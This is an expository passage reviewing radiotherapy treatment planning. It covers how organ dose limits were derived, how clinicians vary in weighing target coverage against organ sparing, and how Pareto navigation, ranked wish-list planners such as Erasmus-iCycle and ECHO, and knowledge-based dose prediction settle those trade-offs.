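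Some organs take precedence over target coverage. *Intracranial dose constraints in IDH-wildtype glioblastoma* (Donnini and Tini, 2026) compares guidelines for treating an aggressive brain tumour. One set puts the dose limits for the brainstem and optic nerves ahead of covering 95% of the target, because damage to these organs is severe and permanent. Another tells clinicians not to sacrifice coverage to spare the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Donnini and Tini want clinicians to record every sacrifice of coverage, including the organ, the dose limit and the amount of coverage lost. Without these records, nobody can later find out whether the trade-offs were good ones.

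Finally, the radiation oncologist accepts the plan or sends it back, and may knowingly accept one that exceeds a limit. Marks and colleagues write that treatment for advanced lung cancer may routinely exceed the usual limits for the lungs and heart because these patients typically have no good alternative. They say the physician should tell the planning staff when to set the department's limits aside. An automated planner that applies the limits to every patient would also need someone to tell it when to set them aside.

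### Where the dose limits come from

In 1991 Emami and colleagues published the doses that various organs could tolerate when radiation reached a third, two thirds or all of the organ. Good data were scarce, so they set the numbers by consensus from clinical experience and opinion, as Bentzen, Constine and colleagues (2010) recount in *Quantitative Analyses of Normal Tissue Effects in the Clinic (QUANTEC)*. The QUANTEC project set out to update those numbers from published studies, and its reviewers found more than 70 papers on lung inflammation alone. Later projects cover newer treatments. HyTEC, for example, pooled 51 reports of brain damage after radiosurgery, which delivers a high dose in one or a few sessions.

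A dose limit combines an estimate of how often an injury occurs with a decision about how often is acceptable. Marks and colleagues explain that the doses in QUANTEC's summary table generally correspond to low rates of severe injuries, such as the death of brain tissue, and higher rates of less severe ones, such as erectile dysfunction. A clinic that adopts a limit therefore also adopts a value judgement, even when the limit rests on good data.

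The estimates are also rough. Bentzen and colleagues cite a comparison of six published models that predicted severe lung inflammation in the same 47 patients. The predictions ranged from 4% to 21%, or about 2 to 10 patients. Another model, fitted to 219 patients at one university, performed poorly on 129 patients from a trial. Two reasons are that clinics under-report complications and researchers outline organs inconsistently. Much of the evidence also comes from older techniques, which gave part of an organ a fairly even dose. Current techniques often spread a low dose through much more of the organ.

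More than ten years after QUANTEC, *Modeling for Prediction of Radiation-Induced Toxicity to Improve Therapeutic Ratio* still listed failures to predict complications in new groups of patients as one reason for a new effort. By then, most planning offices had the QUANTEC tables on the wall. Such tables can make the numbers look more settled than they are. For example, *Dose–Volume Constraints fOr oRganS At risk In Radiotherapy (CORSAIR)* condenses 675 papers, documents and websites into reference tables that give one value for each limit, even where the sources differ.

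Whether a plan passes can depend on which published dose limits are used. Donnini and Tini report that QUANTEC permits up to 59 Gy in 1 to 10 ml of the brainstem, while European guidance limits the interior to 54 Gy and the surface to 60 Gy. A plan that gives 57 Gy to 2 ml in the middle of the brainstem, in fractions of about 2 Gy, meets the QUANTEC limit but exceeds the European one.

The prostate directive is stricter than QUANTEC, although that is hard to see from the raw numbers because the fractions differ in size. The usual conversion to 2 Gy fractions is

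equivalent dose = *D* × (*d* + *r*)/(2 + *r*)

where *D* is the total dose, *d* is the dose per fraction and *r* describes how sensitive a tissue is to fraction size. For late damage to the rectum a common value of *r* is 3 Gy, but it is uncertain. If a man has 20 fractions, 56 Gy arrives as 2.8 Gy at a time and is equivalent to about 65 Gy. The directive allows that dose to reach 15% of the rectum. The QUANTEC figure, as *The feasibility of a dose painting procedure to treat prostate cancer* gives it, is 25%.

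Limits stricter than QUANTEC's may well prevent some injuries. In *Rectum and Bladder Toxicity in Postoperative Prostate Bed Irradiation*, about 10% of men had at least moderate bowel complications even though their plans met the QUANTEC limits. The same paper cites a study of four sets of limits in which no man whose plan met the strictest set had such complications within four years. However, *Carbon Ion Dose Constraints in the Head and Neck and Skull Base* points out that overly strict limits reduce target coverage and therefore the chance of controlling the tumour.

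### Why meeting every limit is not enough

Risk keeps rising with dose and volume, with no jump at the limit. Bentzen and colleagues describe how the field moved towards accepting this after first looking for a safe dose. If a man's anatomy would allow a plan with 15% of his rectum at 48 Gy and the same target coverage, a plan at 27% is poor for him, even though it meets the optimal limit. Bentzen and colleagues consider population-wide limits very important but write that they "can obviously not stand alone".

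A plan can also meet a limit in an unhelpful way. Physicians often judge lung plans by V20, the share of the lung that receives 20 Gy or more. Marks and colleagues warn that a planner, or the optimiser, can put a kink in the dose-volume histogram at exactly 20 Gy. A large part of the lung might then receive 19 Gy, and V20 would still look excellent. The prostate directive leaves less room for this because it sets limits for the rectum at seven dose levels.

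Which part of the organ receives the dose can also matter, and a histogram does not show this. In mice, irradiating the base of the lung caused inflammation more often than irradiating the same volume at the top or in the middle, although some of the effect may have come from airways that the researchers had included in the outline.

A limit may also come from patients very different from the one being treated. A common limit for the hippocampus is based on the memory of 18 adults with benign or slow-growing tumours, tested 18 months after treatment. In the main trial of the standard drug for glioblastoma, half the patients had died by 14.6 months. Their memory still matters, and other studies have found a decline within six months. But researchers who tested the same threshold in glioblastoma patients found no statistically significant link with mental decline. Donnini and Tini recommend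 sparing the hippocampus where coverage allows and using the threshold as a benchmark for reporting rather than a requirement for the plan.

### What happens when clinicians judge the same plans

In *Exploration of clinical preferences in treatment planning of radiotherapy for prostate cancer* (2020), Kyroudi, Petersson and colleagues asked nine radiation oncologists and ten medical physicists to rate pairs of plans for five patients. All the plans were Pareto-optimal, so better sparing of the rectum meant more underdosing of the planning target volume. The oncologists preferred plans with 2.5 to 4% underdosing, and the physicists preferred 1 to 2.5%. Marks and colleagues advise physicians to protect target coverage first, which is closer to the physicists' preference.

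The researchers then showed both groups the whole curve of possible plans and asked them to pick one. They consistently chose plans with only 0.5 to 1% underdosing, which is outside the range either group had favoured before. They may have seen from the curve how little the rectum gained from each further loss of coverage, or the bend in the curve may simply have caught their eye. Either way, the clinicians had no fixed view of how much target coverage to give up to spare the rectum, and their preferences depended partly on how the researchers presented the choice.

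*Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer* (Nemoto, Saito and colleagues, 2025) reports a disagreement between two radiation oncologists. They compared an automated plan with a manual one for each of 16 patients, without knowing which was which. Eight patients had tumours in the outer lung and eight near the centre of the chest. The oncologists first checked the automated plans against the dose limits of two Japanese research protocols and found them all acceptable. They then chose which plan they would rather use, considering factors the protocols do not specify, such as the shape of the dose distribution.

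For the outer tumours, one oncologist preferred the automated plan for five of eight patients (62.5%) and the other for three (37.5%). They made the same choice for six of the eight, so the gap in percentages reflects only two patients. For the central tumours, they agreed on five of eight. The first oncologist preferred the automated plan in 68.75% of these cases, with one tie counted as half a case, and the second again in 37.5%. Nemoto and colleagues report that the oncologists favoured automated plans more often for central tumours than for outer ones, but the difference comes entirely from that half case.

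In all five disagreements, the first oncologist was more favourable to the automated plan than the second. If the two had differed at random, all five would go the same way about one time in 16. This is weak evidence, but it suggests a consistent difference in preference more than carelessness. One possible explanation is that the automated plans, on average, exposed more of the healthy lung to low doses. The share receiving at least 5 Gy was 16.2% in the automated plans and 13.3% in the manual ones for outer tumours, and 23.9% against 18.9% for central tumours. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a comparison of eight patients can easily miss a real one, and an oncologist who worries about low doses to the lung might have noticed it. Two of the researchers owned stock in the company that makes the software, and three had received grants from it. Blinding partly protects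 the oncologists' choices from this conflict of interest.

### Do clinicians ask the patient?

Most patients seem to want a say once they understand the choice. *Do prostate cancer patients want to choose their own radiation treatment?* (2006) reports on 150 Dutch men, average age 70, who were about to be treated for localised prostate cancer. A decision aid explained how 70 Gy and 74 Gy differed in the chance of cure and in side effects. Each man could then choose his dose or leave it to the physician, and 79% chose for themselves. The men's earlier statements about whether they wanted to take part in the decision did not predict who would. *Offering a Treatment Choice in the Irradiation of Prostate Cancer* compared these men with 144 others who received a fixed dose. Those given the choice were better informed and took a more active role, and their well-being did not suffer.

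Few patients get such an offer in ordinary practice. van Hienen, Offermann and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the care gap*, found that 88.3% of radiotherapy patients preferred to share decisions with their physician, but only 23.1% had experienced a choice at their first consultation. (The article's highlights originally stated that 23.1% had not experienced one, which van Hienen and colleagues later corrected.)

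*Talking about treatment benefits, harms, and what matters to patients* analysed recorded consultations with 40 patients at one radiation oncology clinic. The clinicians mentioned a median of eight possible harms and gave numbers 17% of the time. Immediately afterwards, the patients remembered a median of two. Patients who remember so few harms, mostly without knowing how likely they are, are poorly placed to say which risks they would accept to avoid others.

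Patients' priorities may also differ from what healthy people would guess. *Could Primary Chemoradiotherapy in T2 Glottic Cancers Yield Results Comparable* summarises a review of 20 studies on the preferences of people with head and neck cancer, whose treatment can damage the voice and swallowing. Of these patients, 75% ranked cure first and 93% ranked it among their top three priorities. They were also more willing than people without cancer to endure harsh treatment for a better chance of long-term survival. These results support putting coverage first in head and neck cancer, although that may not suit the minority who did not rank cure first. The results are less relevant to a man of 75 with a slow-growing prostate cancer, who may live for many years with any bowel damage the treatment causes.

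The Dutch men chose between two prescriptions. Offering a patient two plans with the same prescription, one that spares the rectum more and one with better coverage, would be harder. The physician would have to translate 27% or 35% of the rectum at 48 Gy into a chance of bleeding, and a small loss of coverage into a chance of recurrence. With models as uncertain as those for lung inflammation, the physician could honestly give only a wide range.

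### Inconsistency or a difference in values?

Some variation between plans is plainly unwanted. Replanning patients from a prostate cancer trial lowered the predicted risk to the rectum without reducing target coverage, so no difference in values could justify the original plans. Nor could a difference in values justify two people outlining the same rectum differently. If all variation were like this, the remedy would be to standardise as much as possible, and an automated planner that applied the same rules to every patient would be an improvement even if its rules were only average.

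Oncologists and physicists can also differ in their choices among plans that are all Pareto-optimal, as in the study by Kyroudi and colleagues. These differences involve no mathematical error, and if there is no objective way to weigh harm to one organ against harm to another, nobody can show that either group was wrong. On this view, a single standard would impose one group's values on everyone else's patients.

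This defence of variation is weaker than it looks, because the values that should count are mainly the patient's. Clinicians who adapted plans to what patients want would vary their choices from patient to patient, but in both studies the variation was between clinicians choosing for the same patient, whose wishes were not part of the comparison. If a man's risk of bleeding depends on which oncologist is on duty, it doesn't help him that both oncologists hold reasonable views.

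There is a good case for standardising the outlines, margins and mandatory limits, and for setting a default balance between target and organs, provided that physicians can depart from it for a particular patient and record why. The case for making every hospital adopt the same default is weaker, because the right limits are uncertain and it would be harder to learn whether other limits work better if all hospitals used the same ones. However, comparing hospitals would teach us little unless they also recorded complications properly.

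Some developers of automated planning already allow for such differences. In *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*, two hospitals each adjusted the same prostate planner to their own preferences using ten past patients, then tested it on 20 more. Staff explored different trade-offs on screen and chose the balance they wanted. The planner applied that balance to every test patient at the hospital, so its plans reflected the preferences of the staff who had set it up.

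## How do rule-based planners settle the compromise in advance?

A rule-based planner is software that follows a written list of goals in order of priority, which clinicians agree on once for everyone with the same type of cancer. Nobody has to adjust weights for each patient, but the clinicians must decide how much protection of one organ to give up to protect another before they have seen the patient's scan. Another method leaves that decision until afterwards.

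### Pareto navigation

In Pareto navigation, a person chooses among plans that the software has already computed. After someone lists the constraints and objectives, the software runs the optimiser repeatedly with different weights, and each run gives one Pareto-optimal plan. For *n* objectives, it needs at least *n* + 1 plans. The program used in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) computes about 4*n* by default. The physician sees a slider for each objective, and moving one changes the dose map immediately because the software only has to mix finished plans. An equal mixture of two plans gives the average of their dose maps.

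Two plans are enough for the two-beam case described earlier, where the beams together must give the target 60 Gy. Sending everything through beam 1 delivers 36 Gy to organ 1 and none to organ 2, while sending everything through beam 2 delivers 30 Gy to organ 2 and none to organ 1. With the slider in the middle, organ 1 receives 18 Gy and organ 2 receives 15 Gy. In real cases, a mixture is usually slightly worse than the best plan with a similar balance, so computing more plans makes the navigation more accurate. Craft warns that the choice of constraints matters a great deal. If they are too tight, there are no plans to navigate, and if they are too loose, computing time goes to plans that nobody would use.

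Computing the plans used to be slow but is getting faster. *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans* reports computing 441 plans in under two minutes, one for each combination of settings on two sliders with 21 positions each.

Craft thinks the physician should move the sliders, since the physician is best qualified to judge the trade-off. Müller and colleagues tried this at Massachusetts General Hospital with 10 prostate and 12 brain tumour patients whom the physicians had already treated. The physicians took an average of 10 minutes to make a prostate plan, using about nine sliders, and 16 minutes to make a brain plan, using about 15. Their prostate plans gave a high dose to less of the rectum and bladder than the dosimetrists' earlier plans for the same men, but covered the planning target volume less well.

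Two weeks later the physicians compared the plans without knowing which was which. They preferred the dosimetrist's plan for six of the ten prostate patients and their own for two. For the brain tumours, they preferred the dosimetrist's plan in six cases and their own in three. A second physician, who had not done any planning, preferred the navigated prostate plans by five to three. These numbers are too small to show that either kind of plan is better, but they suggest that the plan a physician chooses with the sliders is not a very stable guide to what the same physician wants. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* also reports appreciable variation between physicians in this step, and describes the step as especially demanding for those with little experience of navigation.

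### Ranking the goals

Ranked optimisation, also called lexicographic optimisation, settles the compromise by ranking the objectives in advance. The software optimises them in order of importance and turns each result into a limit for the steps that follow. In an example from Craft, every step limits the spinal cord dose to 45 Gy. The software first maximises the chance of tumour control, reaching 98%. It then minimises the mean lung dose while keeping the chance of tumour control at 97% or more. This allowance of one percentage point, called a slip factor, leaves some room for the lower-ranked goals.

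In the two-beam case, beam 1 leaves 0.6 of its target dose in organ 1 and beam 2 leaves 0.5 in organ 2. If organ 1 ranks first and the software reduces its dose as far as it can, it switches off beam 1. Organ 2 then receives 30 Gy, and no choices remain for the second step. If the software may instead stop once organ 1 is down to 12 Gy, beam 1 can supply 20 Gy of the target dose and beam 2 the other 40, so organ 2 receives 20 Gy. With a stopping value of 9 Gy, organ 2 receives 22.5 Gy. Organ 1 ranks first in all three plans, so the ranking alone does little to determine the compromise, and the clinical decision is the choice of stopping value.

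The best-known system of this kind is Erasmus-iCycle. The Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam introduced it in 2010 and was using it for about 600 patients a year by late 2014. The system follows a "wish-list" of constraints and ranked objectives, most of which have a goal value. According to van Haveren (2021), in *Automatic Configuration of Fast Automated Multi-Objective Treatment Planning in Radiotherapy*, the software goes through the list twice.

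On the first pass, the software minimises each objective in turn. If the result reaches the goal with 3% to spare, the goal itself becomes the limit for later steps. Otherwise, the limit is the lowest value found plus 3%. For example, if the goal is 10 and the software can only reach 15, the limit is 15.45. On the second pass, the software minimises the objectives again in order of rank, this time as far as possible within all those limits.

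The second pass can change the plan considerably. For example, if the goals are 12 Gy for organ 1 and 25 Gy for organ 2, both are achievable, so they become the limits after the first pass. The software then lowers organ 1's dose as far as organ 2's limit allows, which results in 6 Gy for organ 1 and 25 Gy for organ 2. The lenient goal for the lower-ranked organ has therefore helped the higher-ranked one. The clinic can prevent this by marking 12 Gy as "sufficient". The software then does not lower organ 1's dose below 12 Gy, and organ 2 gets 20 Gy as before.

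### What a wish-list contains

Head and neck cancer needs a long list because so many organs lie close to the target. The Rotterdam list for a prescription of 46 Gy has 18 ranks. These are the ones for target coverage and for the mean dose to organs:

| Rank | Structure | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning target volume | Set level of coverage, marked as sufficient |
| 2 | Parotid glands | 39 Gy |
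| 3 | Submandibular glands | 39 Gy |
| 5 | Parotid glands | 30 Gy |
| 7 | Parotid glands | 20 Gy |
| 9 | Oral cavity | 39 Gy |
| 12–14 | Larynx, swallowing muscles, oesophagus | 34.5 Gy each |
| 16 | Parotid glands | 10 Gy |
| 17 | Submandibular glands | 10 Gy |

Three of the other ranks make the dose fall quickly outside the target. The rest limit the dose to the spinal cord and brainstem, the inner ear, the outer 2 cm of the body, and the remaining tissue. The parotid and submandibular glands make saliva, and at a mean dose of 39 Gy the estimated chance of a complication is about 50%. These glands appear several times in the list so that the software does not protect them completely before it moves on to other goals. If the list set a goal of 10 Gy for the submandibular glands at rank 3, the oral cavity might receive an unacceptably high dose.

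The goals sometimes have less influence than in the two-beam case. In a Rotterdam wish-list for prostate cancer, the top-ranked objective was the rectum's generalised equivalent uniform dose with *a* = 12, with a goal of 30 Gy. One patient's plan came out at 62.2 Gy, and his mean rectal dose was 30.4 Gy against a goal of 10 Gy. The bladder ranked only ninth but had an easy goal of 40 Gy, and its mean dose was 33.0 Gy. When a goal is far out of reach, changing it by a few gray has no effect. The compromise then depends on the ranking and on the 3% slack that the software allows after each step.

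### Tuning on earlier patients

A clinic starts with a rough wish-list for a group of patients and tests it on a few it has already treated, typically five to ten. Oncologists, physicists and planning staff review the results, using these patients' manual plans as a guide, and change the list. They repeat this until nobody can suggest an improvement. The software then applies the same list to every new patient in the group.

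Rule-based planners are sometimes tuned on very few patients. In *Enhancing Radiotherapy for Locally Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Patients with iCE*, one oncologist and one expert planner judged plans for five patients, then made final adjustments with four more. They ranked target coverage first, followed by the mean doses to the lungs, heart and oesophagus. This ranking might work well for most people with lung cancer, but nine patients cannot include many of the unusual tumour shapes and positions.

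*Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* criticises this kind of tuning as the old trial and error, carried out for a group instead of a single patient. There are too many combinations of settings to try, and each change requires new plans. Its alternative is the on-screen tuning described earlier, which can start from one patient. In a test with ten patients, two different balances were chosen for the first patient, and the resulting plans differed by 7.4 Gy in mean rectal dose. The same change of settings produced an average difference of 8.7 Gy across the other nine. A preference chosen on one prostate patient can therefore carry over fairly well to others, though the paper says that cancers with more variable anatomy may need extra rounds of navigation on outlying patients.

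Clinics use a commercial planning system called Monaco to reproduce the Erasmus-iCycle plan in a form the machine can deliver. *Complementing Prostate SBRT VMAT With a Two-Beam Non-Coplanar IMRT Class Solution* explains that they do this, rather than treat patients with the original plan, for practical and legal reasons. Monaco also has its own version of the wish-list method, mCycle, which *Fully automated volumetric modulated arc therapy technique for radiation therapy* applied to breast cancer.

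### One optimisation instead of a sequence

Going through a long list takes time. For head and neck cancer, Erasmus-iCycle had to solve an average of 28 optimisation problems per patient, while the lexicographic reference point method needs to solve only one.

The clinic supplies a series of reference points instead of a ranked list. Van Haveren derived these points from the existing wish-lists. Each point contains one value per objective, all of which clinicians consider equally important to reach, and each point is more demanding than the one before. The software scores each objective on a common scale of dissatisfaction, based on how far its value has progressed through the series, and then makes the worst score as low as possible. The spacing of the points preserves the order of priority, so an organ that should improve early has a large drop in dose between the first few points.

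In the two-beam case, suppose 12 Gy to organ 1 is as bad as 24 Gy to organ 2, and the ideal dose to each is zero. The scores are organ 1's dose divided by 12 and organ 2's dose divided by 24. The worse score is lowest when the two are equal, at 10.6 Gy for organ 1 and 21.2 Gy for organ 2.

Looking only at the worst score can miss a bargain, since a tiny loss on one objective might allow a large gain on another. The full method therefore minimises

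max(*s*ᵢ) + Σ *ρ*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the score for objective *i* and *ρ*ᵢ is a trade-off parameter. In a test problem with two objectives, van Haveren first set both parameters close to zero and got values of 1.50 and 5.47. With larger parameters the result was 1.56 and 4.50. The first objective had become worse by 0.06 and the second had improved by 0.97.

Van Haveren, Ogryczak and colleagues (2017), in *Fast and fuzzy multi-objective radiotherapy treatment plan generation*, compared the two methods in 15 patients with head and neck cancer. The average computing time fell from 209.2 to 9.5 minutes. Target coverage and most of the typical organ doses were practically the same, but some patients got a noticeably different compromise. In patient 4, the faster method lowered the predicted risk to the right submandibular gland but slightly raised the risk to the left parotid gland and the doses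 to the larynx, swallowing muscles and oesophagus. In patient 8, it reduced the dose to the oesophagus and one of the swallowing muscles, but the high-dose region fitted the target a little less closely.

The researchers regard these as good trades because the gains were large and the losses small. All the plans were Pareto-optimal, so preferring one to another is a clinical judgement. Patient 4's new plan departs from the strict ranking that Rotterdam's clinicians had agreed on, under which improving a lower-ranked goal may worsen a higher-ranked one by no more than a permitted amount.

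In *Lexicographic extension of the reference point method*, van Haveren, Breedveld and colleagues (2017) cut the average planning time for 30 prostate cancer patients from 12.4 to 1.2 minutes. The share of the rectum receiving 75 Gy fell by half a percentage point on average, while the mean bladder dose rose by 1.9 Gy on average and by 6.5 Gy in the worst case. The researchers considered none of these dose changes clinically relevant.

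The trade-off parameters function as weights, although they act on a common scale rather than on squared gray. They also need tuning. The researchers adjusted them by hand until the new plans for five of the 30 men resembled the old ones. When they set every parameter to 0.01, some of the plans were clinically unacceptable. In Van Haveren's later work, software sets the parameters from earlier plans, which makes the method more like planners that learn their priorities from data.

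### Hierarchical optimisation at Memorial Sloan Kettering

The largest clinical record of rule-based planning comes from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which has used its own system, ECHO (Expedited Constrained Hierarchical Optimization), since April 2017. In *Automated intensity modulated treatment planning*, Zarepisheh, Hong and colleagues describe how ECHO treats the essential dose limits as constraints from the start. Within those limits, it first improves target coverage, then lowers the organ doses, and finally smooths the beams so that the machine can deliver them more easily. For lung cancer with a prescription of 60 Gy, the constraints in *Deep Learning 3D Dose Prediction for Conventional Lung IMRT* (2021) include a mean lung dose of at most 21 Gy and no more than 37% of the lungs receiving 20 Gy or more.

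ECHO also corrects for the loss of quality that can occur when software converts beamlet intensities into leaf movements. It sends its result to the hospital's commercial planning system, measures how much the delivered dose would differ from the intended one, and optimises again with that difference included. The commercial system calculates the final dose.

A person starts ECHO after contouring and beam set-up, then checks the plan it returns. If the plan misses any of the criteria, they can change a few settings and run it again. *Clinical experience of automated SBRT paraspinal and other metastatic tumor planning* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) covered 640 plans, most of them for tumours in or beside the spine. One run was enough for 79.7% of cases. Another 13.3% needed a second run with minimal adjustments, and 7.0% needed at least two more runs with significant adjustments.

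*Automated clinical-criteria-driven optimal planning* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that ECHO had produced 6,764 plans for over 6,000 patients by October 2022. A single run was enough for 88% of prostate cases but only 61% of lung cases and 63% of spinal ones. The spinal figure is well below the earlier one, perhaps because staff had begun to use ECHO for harder cases. A rerun does not always mean that the fixed priorities were wrong for the patient. Lung plans were most often rerun because staff had changed the beams, and next most often because the clinical criteria had changed. Spinal plans, though, were most often rerun because they had missed some of the criteria.

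Zarepisheh, Jhanwar and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated and flexible radiotherapy treatment planning with ECHO* that ECHO has been used for over 10,000 treatments and that planning time has fallen from a full day to about half a day. Before using ECHO for a new type of case, the hospital compares ECHO's plans with manual ones for earlier patients, such as 75 with spinal tumours or 20 with lung tumours.

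### Can one ranking suit every patient?

A ranked list is attractive mainly because clinicians can read it. An oncologist who thinks the oral cavity should come before the parotid glands can see that the Rotterdam list puts it after them and argue for a change. The list also stays the same regardless of who is on duty or how busy the department is, which removes one cause of variation between plans.

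*JulianA* (2023), which presents a rival planner, calls ECHO an uninterpretable black box because it relies on a commercial solver. This objection seems less serious than it sounds, because clinicians need to inspect the goals more than the search. If the problem is convex, any sound solver will find a plan with the same best score. ECHO approximates dose-volume limits, which are not convex, so the search could still affect the plan somewhat.

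A more serious objection is that patients differ. Van Haveren and colleagues justified automation by saying that the decision-making strategy is uniform for each group of patients. A year later, Breedveld and colleagues, including van Haveren, wrote that trade-offs differ for each patient and that there is no "best" plan. Both can be true if clinicians apply the same priorities to different anatomies, but a ranked list captures those priorities only roughly.

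The two-beam case shows how a list can suit a patient badly. In the original patient, lowering the stopping value for organ 1 from 12 to 9 Gy gives organ 2 an extra 2.5 Gy. In a second patient, beam 1 leaves only 0.2 of its dose in organ 1. With a stopping value of 12 Gy, beam 1 can deliver the full treatment alone and organ 2 receives nothing, but with 9 Gy, organ 2 receives 7.5 Gy. A clinic that tuned its list on patients like the first might reasonably choose 9 Gy. The software would then make the same choice for the second patient, adding three times as much dose to organ 2. The fixed 3% slip has a similar problem. Van Haveren notes that nobody can predict its effect on the lower-ranked goals, since that depends on how steep the trade-off is in each patient.

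Developers can list an organ more than once in a ranking, which limits how much protection the other organs can lose to it, or use the reference point method, which takes the size of each gain and loss into account. Staff can also change the settings for an individual patient, as they do with ECHO. Zarepisheh and colleagues argue that hard constraints make ECHO well suited to unusual cases, including more than 2,000 in which it planned repeat radiation near the spine. If a patient's spinal cord has already received radiation, staff can enter a lower limit that the software must meet. Craft proposes that clinics have both kinds of software, using fixed rankings for standard prostate and breast cases and sliders for difficult ones.

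In an earlier Rotterdam study of head and neck cancer, physicians chose the automated plan over the manual one in 97% of cases. This is good evidence that a fixed list rarely does worse than a human planner working by trial and error, but it does not show that the list produced the compromise each physician would have picked from all possible plans.

None of these answers helps much when the patient's wishes are unusual. A professional singer might want the larynx protected ahead of the salivary glands, but the larynx is twelfth on the Rotterdam list. Someone would have to ask about this and change the list for that patient. Misfits caused by anatomy can also be hard to notice, because the software presents only one plan. A physician reviewing the second two-beam patient would see 9 Gy in one organ and 7.5 Gy in the other, both perhaps well within the limits. Nothing on the screen would show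 that another 3 Gy to organ 1 could have spared organ 2 completely.

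## How do planners that learn from past plans, or use language models, choose a plan?

Knowledge-based planning sets goals for each patient, unlike a ranked list, which gives every patient the same goals. The software uses earlier plans to estimate the dose a good plan would give this patient's anatomy, and an optimiser then uses that estimate as its target. The compromise comes from what earlier planners did, so no clinician has to write it down.

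### Predicting the dose

The first systems that learned from past plans predicted a dose-volume histogram for each organ. They learned how this curve depends on the anatomy, which they described with geometric measurements such as how much of an organ lies within a given distance of the target. Planners then used the predicted curves as objectives, and vendors adopted the method, as *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026) recounts. RapidPlan, part of the Eclipse planning system, uses this method.

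Newer models predict the dose in every box of the scan. They use the CT scan and the outline of each target and organ, and sometimes the prescription and beam directions. During training, the model predicts the dose for a past patient, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the difference between that prediction and the dose in the patient's actual plan. The program repeats this many times for all the patients. *Automating RT Planning at Scale* (Gao, Diallo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained model needs about 0.2 seconds for a head and neck case, while a single conventional planning run takes about 20 minutes.

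Researchers usually measure the accuracy of dose predictions with the two scores used in OpenKBP, a public competition with data from 340 head and neck patients. The dose score is the average absolute difference between the predicted dose and the reference plan's dose in each voxel. The DVH score does the same for selected points on the dose-volume histograms, such as the mean dose to a salivary gland. Both scores measure similarity to the reference plan, so a prediction that spared the gland better than the reference would score worse than one that matched it.

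A good average can also hide a large error in one organ. *DoseSteer* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicted a mean dose of 36.9 Gy for a larynx that received 23.2 Gy in the reference plan.

### Imitating the predicted dose

A predicted dose map contains no machine settings, and there may be no settings that produce it exactly. A second step, dose mimicking, therefore looks for beamlet intensities *x* whose dose *Ax* comes as close as possible to the predicted dose *p*:

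minimise Σ *w*ᵢ((*Ax*)ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²

This version counts a rectal dose below the prediction as an error, just like one above it. Programs therefore often penalise only harmful errors, where an organ gets more dose than predicted or the target gets less.

Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RadOncGym*, use a one-sided formula of this kind. Their software reduces the predicted map to a list of quantities for each structure, such as its mean and maximum dose, all defined so that lower is better. If the prediction for one of them is *r* and the new plan's value is *v*, its contribution to the score is

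*w* × [max(*v* − *r*, 0) − 0.00001 × max(*r* − *v*, 0)]

Being 1 Gy worse than the prediction costs 100,000 times as much as being 1 Gy better earns.

Suppose past planners sent 20 Gy through each of three beams, including a wasteful one that crosses both organs, so that organ 1 received 24 Gy and organ 2 received 20 Gy. An optimiser that penalises doses both above and below these values reproduces them. With the one-sided formula, which penalises only higher doses, it drops the wasteful beam and sends 20 Gy through beam 1 and 40 Gy through beam 2. This lowers organ 1's dose to 12 Gy and leaves organ 2's at 20 Gy.

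If the past planners instead used 30 Gy from each of the two good beams, the organs received 18 and 15 Gy. The one-sided formula returns the same plan, because any shift of dose between beams would push one organ above its predicted dose. So one-sided imitation can remove waste from past plans, but it keeps their compromise between the organs when there is no waste to remove.

### What the past plans pass on

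If planners left a salivary gland at 26 Gy when 20 Gy was possible, a model trained on their plans predicts 26 Gy. Training counts that prediction as correct, and nothing in the data shows that 20 Gy was possible. Planners can easily get into the habit of stopping at 26 Gy, because a mean of 26 Gy is a common limit for the parotid gland and a busy planner has little reason to continue once the plan passes. The final plan may still do better than the prediction. But under Miao and colleagues' formula, lowering the gland dose by 6 Gy counts only as much as avoiding a rise of 0.00006 Gy in another quantity of equal weight, so it happens only if it makes the plan practically no worse elsewhere.

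The reference plans often fail to meet all the clinical criteria. In Miao and colleagues' 60 test patients, the reference plans met 73.7% of the individual criteria, and only 15.0% of the plans met all of them. Some criteria were probably impossible to meet for those patients. But a model that imitated these plans perfectly would still miss at least one criterion in 85% of cases, and its plans would not show which misses were avoidable.

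Past plans also reflect different trade-offs. If half the planners gave a gland 20 Gy and the other half gave similar glands 30 Gy to spare the mouth, a model that minimises squared error predicts the average, 25 Gy, which none of them chose.

Gao and colleagues list further reasons why clinical plans make uneven training data. Clinicians outline structures differently, hospitals follow different guidelines, and some plans are more than ten years old and were made with weaker technology. The number of organs outlined per patient in their data ranged from 2 to 24. Developers can discard the worst plans, but that leaves fewer to learn from.

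Gao and colleagues replanned the patients' treatment instead. Their software outlines the organs, sets up the beams and makes a first plan, using RapidPlan's predictions for head and neck cases. It then rates the plan on a scorecard of dose goals, sets objectives somewhat stricter than what the plan achieved, and optimises again until the score stops improving. Each plan takes 0.1 to 1 hour, compared with 3 to 6 hours by hand. They released 3,730 plans for 1,622 patients with head and neck or lung cancer.

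Gao and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that sells Eclipse, write that the automated process "eliminates human bias". This goes too far, because people chose the goals on the scorecard and how many points each is worth, and the first head and neck plans start from a model that had learned from earlier plans. Replanning replaces many planners' compromises with a single compromise, which is an improvement if the scorecard is good, and clinicians can at least read the scorecard. Gao and colleagues also say that they cannot call their plans superior on the basis of scorecards and histograms, because planning is subjective.

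### Correcting a prediction, and patients unlike the training data

A clinician can look at a predicted dose before optimisation but cannot trace it to particular past plans. Cheng and colleagues point out that most predictors also offer no way to adjust it. A planner who disagrees with the prediction has to change the objectives during optimisation, which loses some of the benefit of the prediction.

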